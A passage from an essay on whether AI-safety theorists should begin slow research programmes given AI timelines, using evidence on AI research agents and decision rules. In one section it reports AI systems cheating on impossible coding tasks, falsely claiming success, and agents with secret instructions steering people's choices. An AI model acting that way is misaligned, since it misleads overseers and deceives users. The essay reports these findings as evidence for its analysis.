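This would especially harm slow theoretical research. An agent that took over an agenda like Altair's and abandoned every idea that failed a quick test might report that the agenda was a dead end, and a company with little time might believe it.

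*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a rule meant to prevent this in Station, a system in which AI agents attempt open-ended discovery. A supervising agent has to keep the others on their approved research directions for at least 60 "ticks", the system's units of time. The rule might stop agents from giving up too soon, but Kirgis and colleagues' agents also persisted with directions that were not working, and a fixed period does not help an agent recognize which of the two mistakes it is about to make.

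Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. However, none of the authors lists an affiliation with the companies whose models they tested, and repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. The result is good evidence about AI in mid-2026, when people still had to supply most of the research judgement.

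Other work from the autumn supports this, though less strongly. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026) reports that agents working on a telecommunications problem needed "babysitting" and favored small adjustments over changes to the overall design. That study covered a single industrial task and was not a controlled comparison. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create benchmarks and found that people were still pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas. *Atria Dawn* (2026) adds that the lessons of trial and error accumulate mostly in human researchers, who carry them from one project to the next.

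However, none of these agents is the one that would take over a theorist's work. If AI systems can do all AI R&D without people, they must be able to choose research directions well enough to build better AI. The failures that Kirgis and colleagues found therefore matter most if the handover begins before full automation. They may matter less afterwards, unless AI learns good judgement only in fields where a benchmark quickly shows whether an idea worked.

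### When nobody can grade the work

Kirgis and colleagues could run their test because the reviewers had spent months on the same questions and could see that the papers were poor. No reviewers would have that experience with a new theory of agency. This also makes it hard to test AI systems on hard-to-supervise work, since the test needs a grader with trustworthy judgement.

Ordinary peer review is a poor substitute. Kirgis and colleagues recount that NeurIPS has twice given the same submissions to two separate committees. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the ones that are accepted.

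Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which developers gave AI systems impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and in 29% of cases GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. This is a serious problem for theoretical research because nobody knows in advance which open questions have the kind of answer researchers hope for.

Suppose a company gives an AI 100 theoretical questions, half of which have no positive answer. The AI solves 40% of the other half, or 20 questions. If it also claims success on 29% of the impossible ones, it adds about 15 false solutions. More than two in five of its claimed solutions would then be wrong, even if it made no false claims about the solvable questions. The real rate of false claims on theoretical questions could be higher or lower, but the example shows why a large number of apparent solutions may be of little use without a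 way to check them.

Human approval may not be enough of a check. Pistillo and colleagues describe a trial in which AI agents had secret instructions to favour a particular option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. As far as the description shows, the participants were not experts assessing a theory of agency, but the result is still a reason to ask reviewers for their own judgement before they read the AI's recommendation.

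### Mathematics as a test for theory

Computers can check mathematical proofs, so proofs show what AI can do in theoretical work when grading is not the obstacle. In the most dramatic example, AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September, the one about the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to produce what they describe as a machine-verified resolution.

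The agents worked for a total of 880,000 hours, equal to one agent working continuously for about a hundred years. They generated 130 billion tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that a person reading full time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read them all. Nobody could have supervised the work by reading everything the agents wrote. But a computer can check every step of the final proof, so mathematicians can concentrate on whether its formal statement matches the problem they meant.

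This result weakens one argument for starting theory early, which is that the proofs would still take years after a handover. If proofs were always serial work, 10,000 agents would have been little faster than one, but they apparently took less than four days to solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The agents may have succeeded because each was fast and knowledgeable, not because they divided the work well, so the result doesn't show that all theory can be split up.

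However, mathematicians had precisely defined what would count as a solution before the agents began. In agent foundations, arriving at such a definition may take most of the six years.

One famous success also doesn't show how often AI agents succeed. Companies have good reason to announce the problems their agents solve and less reason to list those they failed to solve with as much effort. In a fairer test, researchers would choose a list of open problems and set a budget in advance, then report every result. A theorist would also need to know the cost, because few people outside a large AI company could run 10,000 agents for even a day.

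### Who chooses the direction inside AI companies

AI companies use agents for research on a much larger scale than any of these tests, but most of what outsiders know about it comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D, up from under 1% in February 2026. Pistillo and colleagues explain that "leads" means AI completes most of a task after a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve the work. Anthropic did not find Claude fully autonomous in any part of the R&D it measured.

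OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that people intervened at least once in over half of the AI agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal part of what the agents wrote, and people still set the company's research priorities.

OpenAI published newer figures in November. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, compared with 13% in March. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better models may not explain all of the increase. The agents succeeded at only 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training and evaluating models. People did similar work for Chen and colleagues' agents by building the benchmarks.

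OpenAI also asked its researchers who had thought of the main ideas behind its latest models. Those working on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the ideas. Some working on the initial training said they had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important insights. Another thought he was still better than AI at knowing which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all confident that this would last. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists research judgement and experiment planning among the agents' remaining weaknesses.

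These figures cover tasks that take a person at most eight hours. A six-year research programme takes a full-time researcher about 12,000 hours, roughly 1,500 times as long. A high success rate on short tasks would not show that AI can connect their results into a theory.

The best outside evidence comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, which found that staff mostly use AI as an assistant. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to model training.

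The investigation also shows why self-reports need caution. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. An individual's productivity can rise much more than a company's progress, but METR still considered these answers very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic survey in May for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

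METR's conclusions are hard for outsiders to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The measure of progress also covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate how much AI has improved at the work a theorist would delegate to it.

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research conclude that people still set the higher-level research directions. Apollo is an independent organisation, but the conclusion relies on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own publications. Pistillo and colleagues also see signs of change. In one recent Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful human contribution was choosing the direction.

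That arrangement would suit a handover well if the person understood the agenda. A theorist could choose the questions and let agents do the rest. If companies also let agents choose the direction, as Pistillo and colleagues expect them to begin doing soon, she would have to convince the agents through her notes that the agenda is worth pursuing. The behavior of the agents in Chen and colleagues' study suggests that this could be difficult for an unpopular line of research.

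### Which kinds of work keep their value

Current evidence suggests very different salvage shares for different parts of a research agenda:

| Work done before the handover | Evidence from 2026 | Likely salvage share |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods for faults that already have benchmarks | Agents did equally well without human ideas | Low |
| Benchmarks and other ways to check answers | Agents improved quickly once they had a score | High |
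| Exact statements of mathematical problems | Agents can sometimes prove very hard results | High if nobody else would have stated the problem |
| Half-finished proofs | Agents may find a proof of their own | Probably low |
| Promising directions for open-ended experiments | Agents proposed similar directions but tested them badly | Low for the direction, higher for a good test of it |
| Definitions and concepts for a new theory | No direct test | Unknown |

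These are judgements about kinds of work, not measured percentages. They also assume that somebody directs agents to the agenda.

The last row matters most for agent foundations and has the least evidence. The salvage share could be near zero if AI cannot develop the concepts, or if it can easily develop better ones alone. It could be substantial if AI needs only a few good definitions to begin. If *M* is 3, the six-year programme needs a salvage share of about 19% to break even on the low estimate after November's forecasts, and no current test shows whether the share is that high.

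### An experiment to measure the salvage share

The test that Bowkis and colleagues propose, in which agents continue completed projects from their records, could measure the salvage share if researchers added Chen and colleagues' comparison and Kirgis and colleagues' method of grading. They would need theory projects that people have finished but not yet published, along with dated notes from the first year. The experiment could work as follows:

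1. Use the same AI model in every run, with the same budget and time limit. Give some agents only the research question.
2. Give other agents the question and the first year's notes, including definitions, failed attempts and the reasons for abandoning them.
3. Give a third group similar notes built around an idea that the original researchers later found to be wrong.
4. Have experts grade the results without knowing which group produced them. Include the finished human work among the submissions, and use a computer to check any formal proofs.

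The estimated salvage share is then

s = (average value with notes − average value without notes) / value of the finished human work.

If the human work is worth 100 points and agents average 45 with notes and 30 without them, *s* is 15%. The third group tests Charbel-Raphaël's worry that handing over a bad agenda could do harm. If its agents do worse than those given only the question, the wrong idea has misled them.

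Small experiments would probably miss the effect of notes. Suppose each run either succeeds, producing a result worth as much as the human work, or produces nothing of value. If notes raise the success rate from 20% to 40%, researchers need about 80 runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 30 runs in each group, they would miss it more often than not. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% would take about 290 runs per group.

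Using the models would cost $720,000 for 80 runs in each of the three groups, at $3,000 per run as in Kirgis and colleagues' study. Reviewing may be the greater obstacle. If an expert needs two days to grade each result, grading all 240 would take 480 working days. Repeated runs on the same question are also not fully independent, so the experiment would need many different projects, and agent foundations probably has too few. Researchers could add projects from decision theory or theoretical computer science, but the results would be less specific to agent foundations.

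The experiment would measure the salvage share only for the models it used. Repeating it with each new generation of models would show whether a head start is becoming more or less valuable. Early human work is losing value if agents without notes catch up with agents that have them, while the case for starting now becomes stronger if only the agents with notes improve.

The theorist could run a much smaller version at the end of 2027 by giving her first-year notes to a few agents and asking each to explain the central problem, propose the next step and say what result would make it abandon the idea. A handful of runs would not give her a reliable figure for *s*, but she would see where the agents misunderstood her notes and could rewrite those passages while she still remembered what she meant.

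## Whether expected value should decide

The theorist has to choose between the six-year programme and the monitoring tool in January 2027, before any experiment can tell her what her notes are worth to AI systems. Her survival probability, her estimate of *M* and her view of leverage are all guesses as well. The calculations so far have combined such guesses by *expected value*. For each possible arrival date *t*, she multiplies its probability, p(t), by the good her work would do if AI arrived then, v(t), and adds up the results:

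Σ p(t) × v(t).

The common defence of choosing by expected value, that it does best on average over many choices, is weak here because transformative AI arrives only once. If it comes early, nearly all slow programmes fail together.

A better defence of using expected value is that the benefit here is itself a change in probability. Suppose the tool would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and the theory would lower it by 0.3 points if it were ready in time. The theory has a 37% chance of being ready, so it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.37 × 0.3 = 0.11 points. Anyone who wants that chance to be as low as possible should prefer the theory, however cautious they are.

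A researcher who decides by expected value can't plan only for the most likely date. In his early 2026 distribution, Daniel Kokotajlo gave the milestone a 35% chance of arriving during the US presidential term from 2029 to January 2033, the most likely term. A researcher who planned only for that term would value the theory at zero and choose the tool, even if *M* were 10, which would make the theory's expected value 3.7 times the tool's. Toby Ord objects in his Forethought essay that such a plan gives up both the hedge against earlier arrival and the opportunities that later arrival would bring. In his reply to Nesov, David Manheim similarly complained that people seem to treat the outcome they think most likely as practically certain.

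Ord also warns policymakers against choosing whichever credible date suits them. He compares those who do to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He expects the uncertainty to last until AI is already changing the world, so waiting for experts to agree is no better.

### When the inputs are guesses

With *M* at 3, the theory's expected value is 2.1 on Ord's forecast but 0.54 on the low estimate after November's forecasts, while the tool is worth 1 on both. A critic could fairly question the usefulness of a calculation whose result reverses when the forecaster changes.

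The theorist can make a single choice without being sure of S, because only its average matters. If she gives equal weight to survival probabilities of 18%, 37% and 71%, their average is 42% and the theory is worth 1.26. Small errors near the break-even point also do little harm. If she believes S is 37% when 30% would be the better estimate, she wrongly chooses the theory but loses only 0.1 in expected value.

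Large errors can do much more harm, so some people prefer a rule that uses no probabilities. One such rule is *minimax regret*. An option's *regret* in a given case is how far it falls short of the best option for that case, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| | AI comes before the theory is ready | AI comes after the theory is ready | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
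| Theory (M = 3) | Worth 0, regret 1 | Worth 3, regret 0 | 1 |
| Monitoring tool | Worth 1, regret 0 | Worth 1, regret 2 | 2 |

A theorist who follows this rule starts the programme, because she risks forgoing 1 if AI comes first, whereas with the tool she would risk forgoing 2.

However, ignoring the probabilities here has the same effect as assuming even odds. Minimax regret favours the theory when *M* − 1 is more than 1, and expected value at S = 50% favours it when *M* × 0.5 is more than 1, so both favour it when *M* is more than 2. If S is really 18%, she gives up nearly half the expected value she could have had, and if S is 5%, she gives up 85%. The rule would even favour a programme that took sixty years, as long as *M* was still 3, because the programme's length affects only the probability, which the rule ignores.

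The choice can also depend on options that she rejects. Suppose she could instead do emergency work at an AI company, worth 3 if AI comes first and nothing otherwise. The best result in the early case is now 3, so the theory's largest regret rises to 3 while the tool's stays at 2. She should switch from the theory to the tool, although neither has changed and she doesn't want the emergency job.

Minimax regret also leaves her relying on *M*, the guess she can check least. Forecasters publish and debate their views on *S*, but *M* is mostly her own opinion of her own idea. The rule is still useful as a warning. If it disagrees with expected value, her choice depends on odds that are far from even, and she should make sure she has good reasons for them.

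RAND, an American policy research organisation, recommends *robust planning*, a looser approach in which people look for actions that do reasonably well in many plausible futures. The recommendation comes from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models drafted and RAND's researchers directed and checked. Planners use forecasts to decide which futures to prepare for, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely. Some investments, such as technical expertise and the ability to evaluate AI systems, are useful whenever AI arrives. Others make sense only on a particular timeline, and RAND wants planners to say so and to decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider.

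RAND's two examples of such evidence are AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. RAND also advises against tying automatic responses to such indicators. AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy dramatically.

Unlike the theory, the monitoring tool is robust in this sense. A theorist who took the advice seriously would try to make the theory more robust before choosing. If she wrote her notes so that unfinished work kept a quarter of its value, the theory would be worth 0.75 if AI came first, and her regret in that case would fall from 1 to 0.25. She could also set a date, say January 2029, to review whether the programme still has a reasonable chance of finishing. Improving the options like this is probably the most useful part of robust planning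 for an individual.

Robust planning still requires probabilities, because somebody has to decide which futures are plausible and what counts as doing reasonably well. People sometimes try to avoid this by arguing that preparing too late is much worse than preparing too early. RAND replies that, taken to extremes, this reasoning could justify almost any amount of precaution. Money and researchers devoted to preparing for an unlikely early arrival are unavailable for anything else, and nobody can count the discoveries lost as a result.

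### Doing the urgent work first

Another argument, which doesn't require comparing timelines, is that people should do the work for short timelines first. They have to do that work now in case AI comes soon, and they will still have time for the rest if it comes late.

This is reasonable for one researcher and a short delay. Suppose the theorist spends 2027 and 2028 on monitoring and then starts her theory, which is ready in January 2035. On Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, her chance of finishing in time falls from 37% to about 30%, and the theory loses about 0.2 of its expected value. If six years of monitoring work are worth 1, the two years are worth about 0.33, which is more than the delay loses. If she would otherwise do the monitoring after the theory, the two orders are almost equally good on Kokotajlo's forecast, but on Ord's it would be better to do the theory first.

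If the yearly chance of arrival is constant, then in January 2029 she faces the same odds for the next six years as she did in 2027, so she has the same reason to postpone the theory again. Someone who always expects transformative AI within a few years could put off slow work until it arrives, even if that takes thirty years.

Nobody can make up for a late start on serial work either. In Nate Soares's 25-year example, a project with a year to spare finishes four years late if people first spend five years on something more urgent.

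Field-building has the same problem. MacAskill and Taylor's Forethought note gives the examples of developing a strong AI safety community in China and supporting politicians in junior offices who may later reach influential ones. Nobody in 2034 can give a politician ten years of experience. The note also reports that the effective altruism community, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. If a new recruit brings in others at that rate, one who joins in 2027 adds between 2 and 6 people by 2035, counting the recruit, compared with at most 1.6 for one who joins in 2033.

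Stopping research and restarting it later is also expensive. RAND makes this point about national research and training, which it thinks governments should keep supporting whatever they believe about timelines. A theory group that disbands for two years of urgent work may lose its members to other jobs.

The sequencing argument is therefore good advice for work that more people or better AI could speed up later, but not for a theory that takes six years of thought. A field with hundreds of people also has little need to do one kind of work before the other, because it can do both at once.

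### One researcher and a whole field

How a field should divide its researchers depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose *x* researchers do a kind of work that deserves weight *w*. If returns are linear, the tenth researcher adds as much as the first, and the total value is the sum of *w* × *x* over all kinds of work. Moving a researcher to work with a higher weight then always increases the total, so everyone should do the work with the highest weight.

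If returns are logarithmic, the total is the sum of *w* × ln(*x*), and one more researcher adds about

w / x.

Moving a researcher to another kind of work helps as long as w/x, the weight of the work divided by the number of researchers doing it, is higher there. The best division makes this ratio equal everywhere by assigning researchers in proportion to weight, so work with twice the weight gets twice as many people.

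The weights could come from the shares of decision importance in Trevor Levin's Multiplier essay. With linear returns, all of a field's researchers would prepare for decisions after 2036, because that period has the largest share. With logarithmic returns, 1,000 researchers would divide as follows:

| When people make the decisions | Decision importance | Researchers preparing for them | The same, if later recruits add 300 after 2036 |
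|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 150 | 195 |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 250 | 325 |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 200 | 260 |
| After 2036 | 40% | 400 | 220 |

The last column accounts for people who have not yet joined the field. If they add the equivalent of 300 researchers to the work on late decisions, fewer of today's researchers need to do it. But people who join in 2033 can't do serial work that had to begin in 2027, so today's researchers who work on late decisions should concentrate on projects that have to start early.

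Levin's leverage figures should not go into these weights unchanged, because that would count neglect twice. The figures are highest for the years before 2029 partly because few people will have worked on the problem by then, and the formula already accounts for this, since w/x is high wherever *x* is low. Using them unchanged would lower the share for decisions from 2033 on from 60% to 32%.

Some of his leverage has other causes, such as the near future being easier to plan for, and that part does belong in the weights. If that part is a factor of 1.5 between one step and the next, about half of the field's effort should go to decisions from 2033 on. Slow research should get less than half, because quick projects in the 2030s can also help with those decisions.

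The formula is biased towards variety. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the best division assigns some researchers to every kind of work, however small its weight. The assumption of logarithmic returns therefore guarantees slow theory some researchers, so the result can't show that it deserves them. The formula is more useful for estimating how many it should get.

An individual researcher should consider which work is furthest below its proper share. If slow research should get 30% of a field's effort but gets 10%, an extra person there adds nearly four times as much as an extra person elsewhere. If it already gets 30%, an extra person adds about the same in either place. Two researchers with the same forecast could therefore be right to choose differently because one chose after a hundred others had moved into slow research.

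Nobody seems to have measured the current division of work well enough to use this. Ord suspects that the field has gone beyond hedging against early arrival and is betting on it, but admits that he can't see everything people are working on. A reader of Delaney suggested a grid with types of work in the rows, timelines in the columns and a rough estimate of leverage in each cell. Comparing such a grid with what people are working on would show where valuable work has too few people. Even rating each cell high, medium or low would be an improvement.

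Personal fit matters most when a field's researchers are already divided about right among the kinds of work, because an average newcomer would then add about as much in any of them. Someone who is three times as productive at theory as at building tools should choose theory unless one more average researcher would add less than a third as much in theory as in tools. In the six-year example, *M* already includes the theorist's talent for theory, so she shouldn't count it again.

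*Hedging* means giving a case more effort than its probability alone would justify, to protect against a bad outcome. Ord strongly recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge more against early arrival, when the world would be least prepared. A funder can easily hedge by splitting a budget. At *M* = 3, putting two thirds into theory programmes and a third into tools gives a regret of about 0.67 whether AI comes early or late.

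If a single theorist divides her time in the same way, her six-year programme takes nine years, and on Kokotajlo's earlier forecast her chance of finishing in time drops from 37% to about 27%. She would do better to specialise and let the field as a whole hedge.

### Whether timelines matter to the choice at all

John Wentworth thinks most disputes about timelines have little bearing on what alignment researchers should do, though whether AI is 10, 30 or 100 years away may matter a lot for humanity's chances. In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2022), he estimates that people would need at most about 18 months to build, test and deploy their current best alignment idea. If takeoff is further away than that, he thinks they should look for better ideas and deeper understanding. For recruiting and training, he puts the threshold at about five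 years.

His thresholds are the delays before work pays off. When a reader asked whether he would care about timelines if deploying the best idea took five years, he agreed that he would care about the chance of takeoff within roughly five years. By the same reasoning, someone considering a six-year programme should care about the chance of takeoff within six years.

In 2022, Wentworth could assume that most forecasters were very confident takeoff would not begin within 18 months. The AI Futures Project now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, so timelines now matter by Wentworth's test.

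The reader also objected that some research, such as defining agency, probably needs a lot of time to pay off. Wentworth disagreed and called this a crux. He expects the most important theoretical progress to come from solving problems that block many approaches, so each solution should help with something soon. He is sceptical of theory that doesn't address such problems. His work on abstraction began with agent foundations, but he thinks it could be useful for interpretability.

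If he is right, the six-year programme looks much better. If the theory delivered its value evenly over the six years instead of all at the end, about 64% of that value would arrive in time on Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, and the break-even ratio would fall from 2.7 to about 1.6. But Altair's agenda would start more slowly than that, and Wentworth's example shows only that the work might help interpretability. A programme that steadily produced usable results would also hardly count as slow.

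Another reader, jacob_cannell, drew a bleaker conclusion from the history of flight, in which scientists worked out the principles of aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers experimented with aircraft. If AGI is less than ten years away, he argued, researchers have probably already done most of the early theory behind it, and starting a research career that will produce nothing for five years is unwise. But this comparison concerns the theory needed to build a machine. People could build AI before they have the theory needed to make it safe, which is what many supporters of agent foundations fear.

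Daniel Paleka replied that timelines also indicate what kind of AI to prepare for. If AI comes within ten years, the first dangerous systems are more likely to resemble current ones, whereas methods for interpreting today's models might fail completely on a later design. Wentworth agreed that the design matters, but thought forecasters should study it directly. That would also help theorists, who need to know whether their theories will apply to the systems people build.

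A longer reply, *Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research (timelines 2 of ?)*, accepts most of Wentworth's premises but rejects his conclusion. It argues that mentorship and research that needs many serial hours have a lower expected value because AGI might be as little as five years away. That possibility does lower their expected value, but how much depends on how likely it is. The post puts AGI about ten years away, give or take five, and the chance of a sudden, explosive takeoff within five years at about 5%. On those figures, a five-year project would keep most of its value.

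The same post recommends building a secure environment for testing dangerous AI, because people will need one eventually and lose little by having it early. RAND favours this kind of robust investment.

*Societal impacts research has no timeline* (2026) makes a related claim about research into how people use AI and how it affects them. It argues that people who expect transformative AI soon are wrong to dismiss this research as useful only on long timelines. If AI goes well but transforms society quickly, people will have less time to adapt and will need the research even more. The argument is meant to hold whether that happens in three months or thirty years.

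The research may be needed no matter when transformative AI arrives, but its usefulness depends on the arrival date. A survey of how people use current models could be ready within three months, while the fellowships and residencies the post proposes would probably produce very little in that time. The post also says that support costs little compared with repairing the damage afterwards, but a funder has to compare that support with the other work the same money could pay for.

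Wentworth's claim is true for more people than these replies suggest. A new forecast should change the theorist's decision only if it moves S across her break-even point, as November's forecasts probably did for an *M* of 3. If survival probabilities range from 18% to 71% and unfinished work is worth nothing, the decision depends on timelines only for researchers whose *M* is between about 1.4 and 5.6.
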